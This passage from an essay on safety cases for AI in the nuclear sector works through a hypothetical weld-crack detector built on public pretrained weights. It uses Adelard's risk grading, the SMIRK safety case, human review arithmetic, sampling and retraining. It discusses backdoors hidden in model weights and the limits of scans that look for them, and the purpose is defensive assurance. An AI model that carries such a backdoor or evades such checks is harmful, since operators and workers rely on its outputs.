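The NRC has also been examining how its existing rules apply. According to its *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*, the workshop was part of a series meant to prepare the agency for safety reviews of future AI applications. NRC slides show that in 2023 an international group was drafting a technical document on AI in nuclear power, with CNSC leading the chapter on implementation.

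Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) offers a way to grade systems by consequence:

| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are easy to detect | Low risk | Low risk | Medium risk |
| Failures are hard to detect | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |

A second scale in the route map rates systems that only inform or advise as low risk, although Adelard adds that misleading advice on a critical decision could still be dangerous. The crack finder is low risk on that scale but medium or high in the table, because a missed crack looks like a sound weld. An unknown training history is a good reason to use the table's bottom row, since backdoors are designed to be hard to detect.

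Adelard also judges in the route map that the British nuclear industry is early in a first phase, lasting one to two years, of identifying gaps. The next phase, expected within one to five years, includes methods for assuring the supply chains of algorithms and the acceptance of the first AI systems in low-integrity roles. For now, an operator that wants to use a public backbone has to work out its own method of assurance.

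### An outline for the crack finder

The table below applies Adelard's ideas to the hypothetical crack finder. The right-hand column lists what the site cannot show if it doesn't know how the public weights were produced.

| Claim | Evidence the site can produce | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The site knows what harm a missed crack could do | Analysis of the whole inspection, including the inspector and the repair decision | Nothing is missing, since the origin of the model makes no difference |
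| The data suit the task | Site photographs sorted by weld type, light and crack size | That the public images were free of tampering |
| The detector finds cracks | Results on photographs kept out of training, by size of crack | That it finds cracks when someone has placed a trigger in view |
| The installed model is the tested one | Full hashes and a signed record of each step from the download onwards | That the download was sound |
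| The model has no hidden behaviour | A scan that found no trigger of the kinds it searched for | The claim itself |
| Other checks catch missed cracks | Inspector's review, and tests of some welds by another method | That a second model built on the same weights would fail independently |
| The system stays safe after changes | Stored files and a complete retest after each change | That anyone could repeat the public part of the training |

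There is a gap beside "no hidden behaviour" because the TrojAI programme found limits to detection. A scan still belongs in the file, but the argument must not depend on it.

The site can test whether its safety case relies on the weights being clean by assuming the detector will never mark another crack. If the remaining checks would still keep the tank safe, the operator does not need to know whether the weights are clean. If they would not, the safety case relies on a claim that nobody can support, however good the other evidence looks.

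### The SMIRK safety case

A complete safety case for a similar network is open to inspection. SMIRK is an experimental system that brakes a car for pedestrians in a simulator. Its main parts are a radar, a camera, a YOLOv5 detector and an anomaly detector (Socha, Borg and Henriksson, *SMIRK*). In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) argue that the detector is acceptable for a deliberately narrow range of driving conditions. They use AMLAS, a University of York method that goes from scope and safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment, and produces 34 items of evidence.

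The car industry standard that guided Borg and colleagues covers hazards from a system that works as designed but perceives its surroundings badly, including misuse that designers can foresee. It excludes deliberate attacks, so they leave security out altogether, and their argument would not cover a backdoor in the YOLOv5 weights.

AMLAS, as they summarise it, also has no stage for earlier training by someone else. Its data and training stages cover the data sets that the developers produce and the training they do on them. A site that started from public weights would have to add the download, its hash and its missing history as a separate item. Adelard's list of parts includes existing models from outside suppliers, so the two approaches could be combined.

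The SMIRK team's lessons also apply to inspection. They found that simulated training data are particularly weak as negative examples, which in their case are pictures without a pedestrian. Simulated images of sound welds would probably have the same weakness, because real welds have stains, scratches and glare that look like cracks. The rule for choosing the best of several trained models also involves a safety decision. For the crack finder, somebody has to decide how many false marks to accept in order to find one more real crack, and the whole team should know what was decided.

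### Limiting the model to advice

The simplest restriction is to let the detector advise and leave every decision to the inspector. How much protection this gives depends on which photographs the inspector looks at. Suppose there are 10,000 weld photographs, 20 of which show cracks. The inspector needs 10 seconds for each photograph and misses one crack in ten, while the detector misses one in twenty and flags 300 photographs in total. Suppose also that their mistakes are unrelated, and that the inspector recognises a missed crack once the detector points it out.

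| Arrangement | Inspector's time | Cracks missed if the detector works | Cracks missed if it marks none of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector alone | 28 hours | 2 | 2 |
| Inspector views only marked photographs | 50 minutes | 2.9 | 20 |
| Inspector views all, then rechecks the marked ones | Up to 29 hours | 0.1 | 2 |

Both arrangements with a detector count as "advice", but only one still works when the model is bad. That one saves the site no time. Adelard also warns that inspectors who expect the software to catch their mistakes may become less careful and gradually lose their skill. If that doubled the share of cracks they missed, they would miss four cracks when the detector failed, twice as many as an inspector working without one.

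Managers will be tempted by the 50 minutes. Adelard notes that organisations sometimes keep a person in the loop to take the blame, even though that person cannot realistically check the AI. An inspector who signs off 10,000 photographs after seeing only 300 is in that position.

### Adding an independent safeguard

The site could accept the 50-minute arrangement and test some of the unmarked welds by another method, such as ultrasound. If the detector has missed 20 cracks, a random tenth of these welds has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If it has missed only one, the chance is 10 per cent. Sampling can therefore reveal that the model has failed badly, but it is unlikely to find a particular crack. Here it would require about 1,000 ultrasonic tests, as well as the necessary equipment and access to the tank.

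A second neural network would be cheaper but less independent. CNSC, ONR and NRC warn that if several reactors use the same AI system, a common cause could make it fail at all of them. A popular public backbone creates that risk even among unrelated sites. Adelard notes that training on different subsets or in a different order may add some diversity, but the effect is unpredictable and each version needs its own full set of tests.

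### Retraining from scratch

One way to retrain is to repeat the ImageNet and COCO training from random starting weights. The builder would then no longer rely on the published file, but would still rely on the public pictures. The builder would also have a complete record of the training run. This approach takes computing time and staff who know how to train large networks, and the model would probably be less accurate if those staff are less skilled than PyTorch's developers.

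The builder could also train the network only on pictures that the site controls. Adelard notes that many public vision collections contain millions of labelled images. Labelling a million at 10 seconds each would take about 2,800 hours, which is feasible for an operator. Collecting them would be harder, because a site that takes 10,000 weld photographs a year would need a century. Training on the site's much smaller collection would remove an attack that may never come, but the network would probably miss more cracks every day.

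Retraining makes most sense where an independent check covers only part of the risk, or where the site expects a capable attacker. If an inspector views every photograph, a backdoor can do little harm, so clean weights add little safety. If nobody views the photographs, the safety argument fails even with clean weights, because the site cannot test the detector on enough cracks to trust it alone.

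### Refusing the component

CNSC, ONR and NRC accept that in some applications the consequences of AI failure may be too severe to justify using it. Rejecting an AI system is right when a wrong output could cause serious harm, no independent safeguard would catch the error, and the operator can't explain where the model's weights came from. Rejection is also reasonable when a simpler device would do the job, such as a light curtain at a press.

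Rejecting an AI system can make workers less safe as well as cost money. The regulators give the example of a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. If an AI system could do the work, the risk that it damages the cabinet may be negligible compared with the radiation dose that workers avoid. An operator who rejects such a system because of its unknown backbone should also consider those doses, and look for a model with better records before returning workers to the glove box. The decision is easier for the crack finder, because without it the site still has its remote camera and the inspector can view the 10,000 photographs in 28 hours.
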